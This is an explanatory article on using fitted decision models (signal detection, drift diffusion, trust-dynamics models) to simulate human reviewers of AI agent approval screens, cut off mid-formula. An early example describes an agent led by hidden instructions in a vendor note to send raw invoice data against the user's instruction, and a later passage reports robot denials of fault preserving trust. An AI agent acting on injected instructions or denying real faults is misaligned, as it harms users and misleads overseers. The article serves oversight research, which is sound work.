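# Simulating human reviewers with fitted decision models before testing AI agent designs on people

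## Reviewers, agent features and the case for simulating first

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that uses software tools to do tasks such as reading files, editing documents, running code and sending messages. Many agents ask a person for approval before taking a consequential step. Others only recommend something, such as a diagnosis, and leave the decision to a person. In both cases, the person who accepts or rejects what the agent proposes is the reviewer. Designers can change what the reviewer sees, and the obvious way to learn whether a change helps is to run a study with people. Before running that study, researchers can test the change in simulation. They fit a mathematical model of decision-making to choices people have already made, then use the fitted model to simulate how reviewers would respond to new designs.

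### One request, four outcomes

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden malicious instructions, and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user allows the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer who looks only at the request would see no reason to reject it, but approving it would violate the user's instruction to send only the totals.

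Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a study on scenarios of this kind. Eighty volunteers judged 12 requests each, half of them harmless and half in breach of the user's instructions. Twenty of the volunteers saw a plain approval prompt with a short description of the action and nothing else. Their 240 decisions fell out like this:

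| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent output correct (120 harmless requests) | Hit: 110 | Miss: 10 |
| Agent output incorrect (120 unsafe requests) | False alarm: 66 | Correct rejection: 54 |

A proposed action is correct if it stays within what the user allowed, and a recommendation is correct if it is true. Accepting an incorrect output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. The errors made by volunteers with the plain prompt were mostly over-reliance.

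People do not always lean that way. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes. When the AI correctly contradicted a person's first judgement, the person switched only 34% of the time. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first judgement, people kept their answer 80% of the time. Both errors occurred, but the typical reviewer in these datasets stuck with their first judgement.

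Reliance is how often a reviewer follows the agent. Nobody can tell from this rate alone whether the reviewer relies on the agent too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, so 97% might be about right. The company therefore showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command mid-session, and only 13.6% rejected it. (Anthropic published the figures in support of a product that replaces most of these prompts, which is a reason for some caution.) This result fills in only the bottom row of the table. Without the same testers' approval rate on safe commands, nobody can tell whether they failed to see the danger or were approving everything.

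Trust is the reviewer's attitude towards the agent, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. It is only loosely related to how closely the reviewer watches the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found, in interviews and a survey of software practitioners, that this oversight depends on how much people trust the agent, how risky the task feels, how much time they have and how tired they are. A tired reviewer may therefore approve requests without checking them, even from an agent they don't trust.

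An agent feature is any change to what the agent shows or asks. Herse, Vitale and Williams (2023), in *Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration*, use the word for changes to an agent's interface and interaction style, such as a disclaimer or a request for more information from the user. Hossain's team compared four approval screens:

- the plain prompt;
- a prompt with the exact details of the action;
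- a prompt that added the user's original instruction and a full log of events in order of time;
- a screen with the same facts as the log, rearranged around one statement of what the pending action would bring about.

False alarms fell from 66 out of 120 with the plain prompt to 52, then 39, then 29 with the rearranged screen. Hits fell less, from 110 to 108, 105 and 103.

### Two hills and a cut-off

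Signal detection theory, a long-established account of how people make yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, explains such numbers by the evidence a reviewer has and the cut-off they set for accepting a request. The evidence is the reviewer's impression of how sound the request looks. Correct requests leave a better impression on average, but a correct one can look odd and an incorrect one can look fine. Plotted on a line from worst impression to best, the two kinds of request form overlapping bell curves, with the correct ones further to the right. The reviewer sets the cut-off somewhere on this line and accepts whatever falls to the right of it.

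Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two hills, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them; *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines both the same way. A negative c means the cut-off is left of the midpoint, so the reviewer leans towards accepting. The hit rate is the share of the right-hand hill that lies to the right of the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the left-hand hill that does. If the reviewer becomes stricter, the cut-off moves right and both rates fall. If the reviewer gets better at telling good requests from bad, the hills move apart, so the reviewer can have more hits and fewer false alarms at the same time.

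The approval screens seem to have done some of each. Had the volunteers with the rearranged screen merely been stricter than those with the plain prompt, cutting false alarms to 29 would have left them accepting about 71% of the harmless requests. They accepted 86%. (The sum pools twenty different people per screen and assumes hills of equal width, so it is rough.)

Designers need different features to shift a reviewer's cut-off than to help the reviewer tell good requests from bad ones. A disclaimer that appears on every request gives no information about which requests are bad, so it would probably shift the cut-off and do little else. A line saying that the attachment came from raw invoice rows tells the reviewer something about that particular request, and could make good and bad requests easier to distinguish.

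Overall accuracy obscures the distinction, and it also depends on how many requests are unsafe. In the study half of them were, and reviewers were right 80.8% of the time with the rearranged screen and 68.3% with the plain prompt. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the plain prompt would give higher accuracy, about 91% to 86%, because reviewers using it approve more of the harmless requests. Those rates might well change when unsafe requests are rare; Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk. Still, a designer who knows both rates can recalculate accuracy for any mix of requests, and can count an unsafe approval as far worse than a needless refusal.

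Authors define the "signal" differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task in which the person looks for signs of risk or bad behaviour. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) likewise count a rejected error as a hit, so their "false alarm" is a miss in the table above. Herse's team and Berger's team treat a correct output as the signal, so a hit is a correct output that the reviewer accepts.

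### Fitted, assumed and language-model reviewers

A decision model is an equation or procedure that turns a few parameters into the probability of each choice. Signal detection, with two parameters, is about the smallest useful one. To simulate a decision, a computer draws a random amount of evidence from the distribution for that type of request, compares it with the cut-off, and records an acceptance or a rejection. The computer can do this with any parameter values, so the simulation's usefulness depends heavily on where those values came from.

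A fitted reviewer's parameter values are estimated from a real person's choices. Suppose someone accepted 18 of 20 correct recommendations and 12 of 20 incorrect ones. Fitting finds the sensitivity and criterion that would be expected to produce those choices, and a simulated reviewer with these values will then accept and reject at roughly that person's rates. Herse and colleagues did this for 118 people who had judged lung X-rays with the help of a recommending agent. Gopnarayan, Aru and Gluth (2023) argue in *From DDMs to DNNs* that research on how people and AI interact should use richer decision models, which also use response times, because their parameters represent psychological quantities such as bias and caution.

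The designer of an assumed reviewer chooses its numbers or its rule. In addition to their study with volunteers, Hossain's team tested monitoring software on its own, with agents running under a setting that approved every request. That is a sensible way to test what would happen if nobody paid attention, but it represents reviewers poorly, because the volunteers rejected 45% of the unsafe requests even with the plain prompt.

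The same model can be run with invented values and with values estimated from data. Berger and colleagues wanted to know when giving one person AI advice works less well than having the person and the AI judge separately, with a second person breaking ties. They first ran their signal detection model over a range of invented sensitivities and criteria to find the conditions under which each arrangement would win. Then they estimated people's actual sensitivities and criteria from the ten datasets to see which conditions applied. The model correctly predicted the better arrangement in 37 of 41 comparisons. The invented values alone could not have shown which arrangement to use, since almost any result occurs for some of them.

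A language model can also play the reviewer. The researcher describes the situation in a prompt and asks for a decision, without setting a sensitivity or criterion. The behaviour depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt, so the choice of model can greatly affect the results. Chen and colleagues had five language models accept or reject an assistant's recommendations, and varied how detailed an account of its own checking the assistant attached. As the account grew more detailed, rejections of correct work rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model but barely changed in two others. The study examined language models as overseers in their own right, not as stand-ins for people, but a designer who used one as a stand-in would get advice about detailed explanations that depended on the model chosen. A separate empirical literature examines how well language models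 reproduce human participants.

### Why simulate before recruiting

Five features that a designer can switch on or off independently already make 32 possible designs. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh list pause buttons, approval checkpoints, undo options, warnings and reminders among the features that builders give users. They also point out that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. Designs can also differ in how they divide decisions between the person and the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a simulated day of 18 agent actions to test three arrangements: the person allowed or denied every action, the agent asked only when unsure, or the person wrote standing rules beforehand.

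Participants, on the other hand, are scarce. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 count by Caine, in which the median user study at leading venues for human-computer interaction had 20 participants, and three quarters had 46 or fewer. Hossain's team had 20 people per screen. They estimated that the rearranged screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log with identical facts, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. A designer still couldn't be confident which of those two screens leads to fewer unsafe approvals.

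Many features have smaller effects than that. In the X-ray experiment behind Herse's simulation, people changed their first answer to follow the agent in 26% of cases with no added feature, 23% with a disclaimer and 22% when the agent asked for more information. A study that shows each version to different people needs about 3,200 independent decisions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 26% to 23%. In practice it needs more, because decisions by the same person resemble one another. Showing every feature to every participant, as Herse's team did, reduces the number needed. The power analysis in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) gave a sample size of 548 participants for detecting a small effect across five conditions.

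Some agents also adapt to the reviewer, for example by showing a disclaimer to someone who has been accepting too much and removing it later. If such an agent can choose among three features before each of ten blocks of decisions, there are 59,049 possible sequences, too many for any study to test on people. Researchers can at least run the agent's selection rule on thousands of simulated reviewers to see whether it settles on sensible choices.

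Some researchers already do a modest version of this to plan their studies. For *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the team fitted a statistical model to data from 57 pilot participants to estimate the chance that a participant would switch to the AI's suggestion. To choose a sample size, they simulated studies with up to 500 participants, found that 300 would be enough, and ended up with 304. Using a simulation to choose a design is harder, because the simulated reviewers must respond to each feature as people would. Adding more simulated reviewers does not make their responses more realistic, since ten thousand of them drawn from estimates on 118 people contain no more information about human behavior than the data from those 118 people.

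### The procedure in five steps

1. Measure. People review agent outputs, some correct and some incorrect, with each feature of interest, and the researchers record all four outcomes. The choice has to be a binary one, and somebody must know the right answer for at least part of the outputs.
2. Fit. The researchers estimate each person's parameters, separately for each feature, so that a disclaimer can show up as a change in sensitivity, in the criterion or in both.
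3. Simulate. They build a population of artificial reviewers from the estimates and run the candidate designs on it, including any agent that adapts as it goes.
4. Check. They compare the simulated choices with human ones. The demanding version uses a held-out feature, one whose data stayed out of the fitting altogether.
5. Test on people. The designs that did best go to real participants, in a laboratory or in ordinary use.

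Herse and colleagues give a similar procedure for applying their method to other tasks. They compare the adaptive agent in simulation with one that picks features at random and one that has no added features. If the adaptive agent gives significantly higher accuracy, it goes on to human trials; if not, the researchers start over by measuring different features. Their procedure has no separate fourth step for checking, although they do some checking during estimation, when they adjust the simulated X-rays until the artificial reviewers' parameters come close to those of the people. The step is worth keeping separate because an adaptive agent can do better in simulation by exploiting a quirk of the artificial reviewers that people do not share, and comparing it with other simulated agents will not reveal this.

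## Decision models that can be fitted to reviewers' choices

Which model a researcher can fit depends mostly on what the study recorded. Signal detection needs only the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Drift diffusion also needs the time each decision took. A third kind of model can estimate how much reviewers relied on the AI's answer when they saw it from the start, provided they also judged some cases without it. Models in which trust changes with experience need a record of what happened in what order.

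### Signal detection

Signal detection places incorrect outputs at −d′/2 on the evidence line, correct ones at +d′/2, and the reviewer's cut-off at c. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are

H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Fitting runs these equations backwards. With z as the inverse of Φ, so that it turns a proportion back into a position on the line,

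d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Take the reviewer who accepted 18 of 20 correct recommendations and 12 of 20 incorrect ones. The hit rate is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate 0.60, and their z values are 1.28 and 0.25. That gives d′ = 1.03 and c = −0.77: some ability to tell good from bad, and a strong leaning towards acceptance. Now suppose the agent adds a disclaimer, and the same person accepts 16 of 20 correct recommendations and 8 of 20 incorrect ones. Sensitivity hardly moves, at 1.09, while the criterion rises to −0.29. The disclaimer made this reviewer stricter without making them any better at spotting errors. (Whether a shift in c amounts to a change in trust is a separate question.)

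The formulas fail when a reviewer accepts everything or nothing. A reviewer who accepts all 20 correct recommendations has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of outputs, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, with a z of 1.98. Another replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2n), where n is the number of outputs. For 20 outputs, this gives a z of 1.96.

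With 20 outputs the two corrections barely differ, but with few outputs they matter a lot. If a reviewer sees six correct and four incorrect outputs and judges all ten correctly, the first correction gives d′ = 2.75 and the second gives 2.53. These are the highest scores any reviewer can get on those ten outputs, so the maximum d′ depends on the number of outputs.

Small counts also make the estimates very noisy. A proportion p estimated from n decisions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Converting it to a z value stretches the error by 1/φ(z), where φ is the height of the bell curve at that point, so approximately

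variance of z(p) = p(1 − p) / [n φ(z)²]

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate come from different outputs, so their errors are independent and the two variances add. The standard error of d′ is the square root of the sum, and the standard error of c is half the standard error of d′.

Suppose a reviewer's true values are d′ = 1 and c = 0.1, and they see six correct and four incorrect outputs. Their true hit rate is 0.655 and their true false-alarm rate is 0.274. The z values of the estimated rates have variances of 0.28 and 0.45, so the standard error is about 0.85 for d′ and 0.43 for c. A 95% interval for d′ would run from about −0.7 (worse than guessing) to 2.7 (excellent). The reviewer would have to judge about 180 outputs to bring the standard error of d′ down to 0.2.

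The approximation is unreliable with so few outputs. This reviewer has about a one in three chance of producing a rate of exactly 0 or 1, so the correction will affect many people's scores. Adding the half-acceptance to everybody's counts reduces the scatter in the estimates a little but pulls them towards zero, which would make good reviewers look more like mediocre ones. Over many repetitions with six and four outputs, a reviewer with a true d′ of 1 would average 0.92, and one with a true d′ of 2 would average 1.72.

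Measuring how a feature changes one person's d′ is harder still. If the same person sees ten outputs with a disclaimer and ten without, the difference between the two d′ estimates has a standard error of about 1.2, which is too large to show how the disclaimer affected that person. With 118 people, as in the X-ray study, the standard error of the mean difference falls to about 0.11 (somewhat more if the disclaimer affects people differently). A study of this size can therefore measure a feature's average effect but provides very little information about any individual.

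Hit and false-alarm rates don't yet give the accuracy of the reviewer and the AI together, because that also depends on how good each of them is alone. Berger and colleagues give a formula for it. If p is the reviewer's accuracy without advice and q is the AI's accuracy,

joint accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

The three terms cover the cases where the reviewer and the AI are both right, where the reviewer is right and rejects wrong advice, and where the reviewer is wrong and accepts right advice. The formula assumes that the reviewer and the AI make mistakes independently, and that reviewers never abandon an answer the AI agrees with. H and F are calculated only from cases where the reviewer's first answer differed from the AI's. A hit rate calculated over all outputs would be too high, because it would include recommendations the reviewer already agreed with.

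One of the ten datasets asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. On their own they were right 51% of the time, barely better than a coin flip, while the AI was right 87% of the time. As an illustration, put in the rates pooled over all ten datasets, H = 0.34 and F = 0.20, which correspond to d′ = 0.43 and c = 0.63. Joint accuracy comes to 64%, far below the AI alone. A designer could try to improve this in two ways:

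- Raise d′ by a full unit, which would be a remarkable achievement for an explanation. Accuracy goes up to 73%.
- Leave d′ alone and move c from 0.63 to −0.63, so that people lean towards the AI as strongly as they used to lean away from it. Accuracy goes up to 81%.

Using this dataset's own rates, Berger and colleagues also conclude that following the AI more often would have been enough to match the arrangement in which a second person breaks ties. But the same change would do harm on book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. With the same pooled rates, moving the criterion from 0.63 to −0.63 would lower joint accuracy from 89% to 87%. So a designer needs to know how accurate the reviewers are by themselves to know which way to move the criterion.

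### Drift diffusion and response times

Drift diffusion treats a decision as a process that takes time. Evidence builds up noisily, moment by moment, until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person then gives the matching response. The model has four main parameters:

- The drift v is the average speed and direction in which evidence builds up.
- The boundary a is how much evidence the person wants before responding.
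- The starting point z is where the process begins, as a fraction of the way from the lower boundary to the upper one. A value of 0.5 means no initial leaning.
- The non-decision time t covers everything else, such as reading the screen and moving the mouse.

The size of the random noise is a matter of convention, as JuliaHub's *Diffusion Decision Model* explains, and here it is 1. With boundaries at −a and +a, the chance of ending at the upper one is

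P(upper) = [1 − exp(−4avz)] / [1 − exp(−4av)]

With no initial leaning this simplifies to 1/[1 + exp(−2av)], and the average decision takes (a/v) × tanh(av) seconds, plus the non-decision time.

Suppose the upper boundary means "accept", and a reviewer's evidence drifts at +0.5 for correct outputs and −0.5 for incorrect ones. With a = 1, the reviewer decides correctly 73% of the time and takes 0.92 seconds on average, excluding non-decision time. Two redesigned approval screens each raise accuracy to 82%. The first makes the reviewer more careful, raising a to 1.5, and the average decision takes 1.9 seconds. The second presents clearer evidence, raising the drift to ±0.75 without changing a, and the average decision takes 0.85 seconds.

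A signal detection analysis could not distinguish these two screens, because both raise d′ from 1.23 to 1.81. The difference matters to a designer because extra caution is likely to fade once reviewers get tired or face a long queue, whereas clearer evidence might keep working. The other two parameters are the starting point, which a disclaimer shown before the output could move towards rejection, and the non-decision time, which a longer screen would increase because it takes longer to read.

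The model suits quick decisions that people make in one go. It fits badly if a reviewer opens the attached file, checks a number, answers a colleague's message and then comes back to click "approve".

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, used drift diffusion to study whom people turn to for guidance. They gave 102 Colombian undergraduates 30 hypothetical scenarios, some about factual questions and some about personal relationships. For each one, the students moved a slider between an AI chatbot on the left and a human on the right. This recorded a choice, a strength of preference and a response time. The lower boundary stood for the AI and the upper one for the human, so a negative drift means that evidence builds up in favour of the AI. The average estimates were:

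| | Drift v | Boundary a | Starting point z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual scenarios | −1.26 | 2.94 | 0.52 |
| Social scenarios | 0.70 | 3.37 | 0.52 |

The students preferred the AI for facts and people for social matters, and this difference was mostly in the drift rate. They started each scenario close to neutral and were only slightly more cautious in the social ones.

Calculating a choice probability from these numbers requires knowing how a is defined. Some programs put the boundaries at 0 and a, so that a is the whole distance between them, and others put them at −a and a, so that a is half the distance, as Stats by Randolph's *Getting Started* points out. The paper doesn't state which convention it follows, but it uses a software package called HSSM. HSSM's *main tutorial* simulates decisions with v = 0.5, a = 1.5 and a non-decision time of 0.2 seconds, and the 20 response times it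 prints average 1.96 seconds. The expected average is about 2.1 seconds with boundaries at −1.5 and +1.5, but only 0.74 seconds with boundaries at 0 and 1.5. So a is almost certainly half the distance, as in the equation above.

Under that convention, a student with the average factual parameters chooses the AI with probability 0.999. If a were the whole distance, the probability would be 0.972, and simulated students would choose the human about 34 times as often. Neither figure describes the real students very well, because the drift varied a lot between scenarios, from −2.47 to 1.19, and students also differed from one another.

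Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas also report that the estimated drift for a scenario correlated at about 0.74 with where students put the slider. They take this as evidence that drift measures trust from moment to moment. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they estimated the drift from students' choices, and those choices were defined by the side of the slider. The AI was always on the left, so a habit of moving left would look like a leaning towards the AI. The students also never judged an answer that could be right or wrong, so the study gives no hit or false-alarm rates. The study does show that response times can help separate a prior leaning from the effect of a particular case.

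Fitting a drift diffusion model takes many decisions. The HSSM tutorial fits one to 500 simulated decisions and gets standard errors of about 0.05 for both the drift and the boundary, but its 94% interval for the drift, 0.57 to 0.75, misses the true value of 0.5. This is only one simulated dataset, and the fitted model allowed for 5% random responses that the simulation didn't contain. Still, ten decisions from one reviewer are not enough on their own to estimate the model's four parameters reliably.

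### Reliance without a first answer

Berger's formula requires the answer the reviewer would have given without advice. Some researchers get it by asking for an answer, showing the AI's recommendation, and then asking again. But most real systems show the recommendation straight away. If a doctor looks at a scan with the AI's diagnosis next to it and agrees, nobody can tell whether the doctor would have made the same diagnosis without the AI.

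Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, developed a model that infers this from cases people judge without help. Its first part predicts θ, the probability that a given person gets a given case right alone:

log[θ/(1 − θ)] = discrimination × ability − difficulty

Ability belongs to the person. Difficulty belongs to the case, and so does discrimination, which is how sharply the case separates able people from less able ones. The second part adds s, the probability that someone switches to the AI's answer when their own is different. If there are only two possible answers,

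P(follow the AI when it is right) = θ + (1 − θ)s

P(follow the AI when it is wrong) = (1 − θ) + θs

The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations a reviewer follows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect ones. Both are calculated over all outputs, including those that match the answer the reviewer would have given alone. A reviewer who would be right 70% of the time alone and who switches in 40% of disagreements follows 82% of correct recommendations and 58% of incorrect ones. Most of those hits are not reliance, because the reviewer would have given the same answer anyway.

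The model estimates s from θ, the person's accuracy without the recommendation, and the share of correct recommendations the person follows. If θ is 0.70 and the person follows 82% of correct recommendations, then s = (0.82 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.40. This estimate is quite sensitive to θ. If the researcher puts θ at 0.75 instead, s comes out at 0.28, and if at 0.65, s comes out at 0.49. The unaided cases therefore have to be as hard as the aided ones, or the model has to correct for the difference, which is why it estimates a difficulty for each case.

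Berger's team used a simpler version of the same idea for datasets in which different people worked with and without AI. For each case, they divided the change in people's answers by the largest possible change, and counted any result below zero or above one as zero. Tejeda's model avoids these impossible values by treating s as a probability.

Tejeda and colleagues tested the model in two experiments where people sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories, such as "dog", "knife" and "truck". In the first, 60 people each judged 256 pictures, 192 with the AI's suggestions on screen from the start and 64 without any. In the second, 75 people each judged 192 pictures, giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. Each participant worked with one of three AIs, of which one was worse than people on average, one was about as good, and one was better.

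The researchers fitted the model to the first experiment only. It gave each person a separate switching probability for each combination of three levels of their own confidence and four levels of the AI's. Because this required 12 probabilities per person, the model also assumed that individuals vary around a common average, which keeps the noisier estimates from becoming extreme. The researchers used the second experiment as a check because they could see people switch in it.

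In both experiments, people switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when the AI was more accurate overall. Final accuracy was also similar: 57%, 62% and 68% with the three AIs in the first experiment, and 56%, 61% and 65% in the second. So asking for an answer first doesn't seem to have changed people's behaviour much, at least on this task. The researchers also tested the model on decisions they had left out of the fitting, a tenth of the data at a time. It predicted the pattern correctly but somewhat underestimated how much the AI improved people's accuracy. Those decisions came from the same people using the same screen, so the test doesn't show whether the model can predict decisions made with a new screen.

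These participants used the AI well, relying on it in a way that ranked in or near the top 10% of all the strategies the researchers considered. In Berger's ten datasets, by contrast, people did not follow two thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. But the conditions here were favourable, because everyone is an expert at recognising dogs and trucks, and participants learned the right answer after every picture. Someone approving an agent's actions may not find out for weeks that one of them was a mistake.

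The natural parameter for a designer to change in this model is s. If an agent starts to display its confidence, people might switch more often when it is sure and less often when it isn't. But s depends on the two levels of confidence and not on whether the AI is right, so the model can't represent the effect of an explanation that exposes a particular error while leaving both levels unchanged. A researcher could account for this effect by estimating separate switching probabilities for correct and incorrect answers, as Berger and colleagues do with their hit and false-alarm rates.

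To make a later comparison easier, Tejeda's team first inferred the most likely unaided answer for each picture and then treated it as if they had observed it. They note that one could instead estimate everything together. Their shortcut leaves out the uncertainty about those answers, so the stated uncertainty about s is probably too small.

### Trust that changes with experience

Tejeda's model treats a person's reliance as fixed, but people react to what an agent does. One way to include this reaction is to use an instance-based learning model, in which a simulated person decides by recalling similar past cases. Another is to model trust as a quantity that rises and falls.

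Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. The totals define a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve confined between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust), and the predicted trust is its mean:

trust = α/(α + β)

Each success adds w⁺ to α, and each failure adds w⁻ to β. The model therefore has four parameters for each person: the starting values of α and β, and the increments w⁺ and w⁻. For most people in Guo and Yang's data, w⁻ was larger than w⁺, so a failure counted for more than a success.

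In one illustration Guo and Yang set the gains to 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Suppose someone starts with α = 100 and β = 50 (made-up values for a person who is fairly trusting to begin with):

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Success | 120 | 50 | 0.71 |
| Success | 140 | 50 | 0.74 |
| Failure | 140 | 100 | 0.58 |
| Success | 160 | 100 | 0.62 |
| Success | 180 | 100 | 0.64 |
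| Failure | 180 | 150 | 0.55 |

The first failure costs 15 points of trust, and the next two successes win back only 6. The second failure costs 10 points, because the totals have grown by then and each new event counts for less. Trust eventually settles at

r w⁺ / [r w⁺ + (1 − r) w⁻]

where r is the agent's reliability. With these gains, an agent that is right 90% of the time ends up with a trust of 0.78, and one that is right 70% of the time with 0.48.

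Under these equations, trust after six events depends only on how many of them were failures. Two failures followed by four successes would also end at 0.55. If first impressions last, or if recent failures affect trust more than earlier ones, this model cannot reproduce those effects.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones. The drones warned of possible threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang learned the typical range of parameters from the other 38. They then used the person's first ten trust reports, and every tenth one after that, to predict the rest. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had removed some of their usual inputs so that all three models used only the drones'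 performance.

The average doesn't show that the model fits some participants badly. These include the people Guo and Yang call oscillators, whose trust swung up and down throughout, and four disbelievers, who reported almost no trust from beginning to end. A simulated population in which everyone updates their trust sensibly would leave out both groups.

The Beta model has two gaps for simulating reviewers. It predicts how much trust people report, not whether they accept the next output, so the designer has to add a rule that connects the two. It also doesn't include agent features, because its only inputs are successes and failures, and the person has to learn about each one immediately. A disclaimer could change the starting totals, and an apology could make a failure count for less, but someone would have to measure those effects. A later extension, *TIP* (2023), also models how people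 in a team update their trust in a robot when a teammate tells them how much he or she trusts it.

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, built a model that deals with both gaps. It is a hidden Markov model, in which the person is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, and moves between them with certain probabilities. The two states in this model are high trust and low trust. The person's state affects what they do next, and can change in response to what happens next.

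Participants played a hospital worker who had to get medicines to patients while also doing a counting task. In each of 60 trials, they could send a robot alone or steer it by remote control. The robot succeeded 75% of the time when it went alone. After a failure, it gave one of four kinds of message: a short explanation, a longer one that also described what was being done about the problem, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it had made a mistake. The researchers recruited 19 people, excluded three who didn't seem to take the task seriously, and pooled the data from the other 16.

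In the high-trust state, people sent the robot by itself on every simple delivery and on 91% of the complicated ones. In the low-trust state the figures were 51% and 46%. The estimated probabilities of being in the high-trust state on the next trial were:

| What just happened | If trust was high | If trust was low |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failed, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
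| Failed, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failed, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failed, denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Person steered the robot | 0.14 | 0 |

The messages are agent features in the full sense, and the model gives each of them its own effect. A denial is the best of the four at preserving high trust, and a long explanation is the best at rebuilding low trust. (Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials when the robot really was at fault.)

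Participants began with a 6% chance of being in the high-trust state. If someone then sends the robot on a simple delivery, that choice is a sign of trust and raises the estimate to 11%. If the robot succeeds, the estimate rises to 30%, and it reaches 45% when the person sends the robot on another simple delivery. If this second delivery fails, the estimate falls to 40% after a denial, 39% after a long explanation, 38% after a short one and 33% after an apology. A long explanation does better than a denial if the person's chance of high trust was below about 42% beforehand, and worse if it was higher.

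The effect on behaviour is much smaller than the effect on trust. In this example, the chance that the person sends the robot on the next simple delivery is 71% after a denial and 67% after an apology. The difference is small because even people with low trust send it about half the time.

High trust was also not clearly good in this task. A successful delivery by the robot alone earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot earned 30. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned 12.5 points on average, less than half of what steering earned. Ignoring the effort of steering and any effect on the counting task, someone who only wanted points should never have sent the robot alone. By that standard, a message that keeps trust high also keeps people relying on the robot too much.

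The researchers fitted the model to people's choices alone, then compared its trust estimates with ratings that participants gave after every trial on a scale from 1 to 10. The estimates rose with the ratings: on the fitted curve, a rating of 2 corresponds to an 8% chance of high trust, a rating of 5 to 50% and a rating of 8 to 89%. The researchers fitted this curve to medians, after averaging both measures over groups of three trials, so it shows the general trend and not how well the model tracks any one person.

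The differences between the messages are also estimated from very little data. Sixteen people with 60 trials each made 960 decisions. Even if they had sent the robot alone every time, there would have been about 240 failures, or 60 per message. If trust was high in half of those, the gap between 0.83 for a short explanation and 0.74 for a long one would have a standard error of about 0.1, which is larger than the gap itself. The true uncertainty is greater, because nobody observed which state people were in. The researchers also pooled all 16 participants, so the model contains no information about how people differ. Simulated reviewers would all have the same parameters and would differ only because of chance and what the robot did.

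## Building a simulated population from the estimates

Fitted parameters describe the people who took part in a study, but a designer wants to know how other people would respond, including unusually careless or suspicious ones. Simulated reviewers should therefore differ from one another about as much as real reviewers do. This variation is harder to estimate than the averages, because random error in the estimates looks just like differences between people.

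### The algorithm

With signal detection as the decision model, a simulation has six steps:

1. Choose whom to simulate. The people behind the estimates should resemble the agent's future users. If they were unpaid volunteers and the users will be accountants, none of the later steps will correct the mismatch.
2. Draw the parameters. Each simulated reviewer gets a sensitivity and a criterion for every design.
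3. Generate agent outputs. The designer decides what share of them is correct.
4. Produce decisions, by comparing a random amount of evidence with the reviewer's cut-off.
5. Repeat for each design, with the same reviewers and the same outputs, so that no design benefits from an easy batch.
6. Compare the designs on hit rate, false-alarm rate and anything else that matters, such as the share of reviewers who approve nearly everything.

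In pseudocode, with q as the share of correct outputs:

```
for each simulated reviewer:
    draw d[design] and c[design] for all designs together
    for each agent output:
        correct = true with probability q, otherwise false
        noise   = random draw from a standard bell curve
        for each design:
            if correct: evidence = noise + d[design]/2
            else:       evidence = noise - d[design]/2
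            accept = (evidence > c[design])
            record reviewer, design, correct, accept

for each design:
    hit rate         = accepted correct outputs / all correct outputs
    false-alarm rate = accepted incorrect outputs / all incorrect outputs
```

To simulate an agent that adapts, the program lets it pick a design before each block based on the decisions so far, instead of running every design on every output.

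A designer who only wants average rates can skip the loop. Suppose d′ and c follow bell curves across the population, with means μ_d and μ_c, standard deviations σ_d and σ_c, and a correlation of ρ. Then

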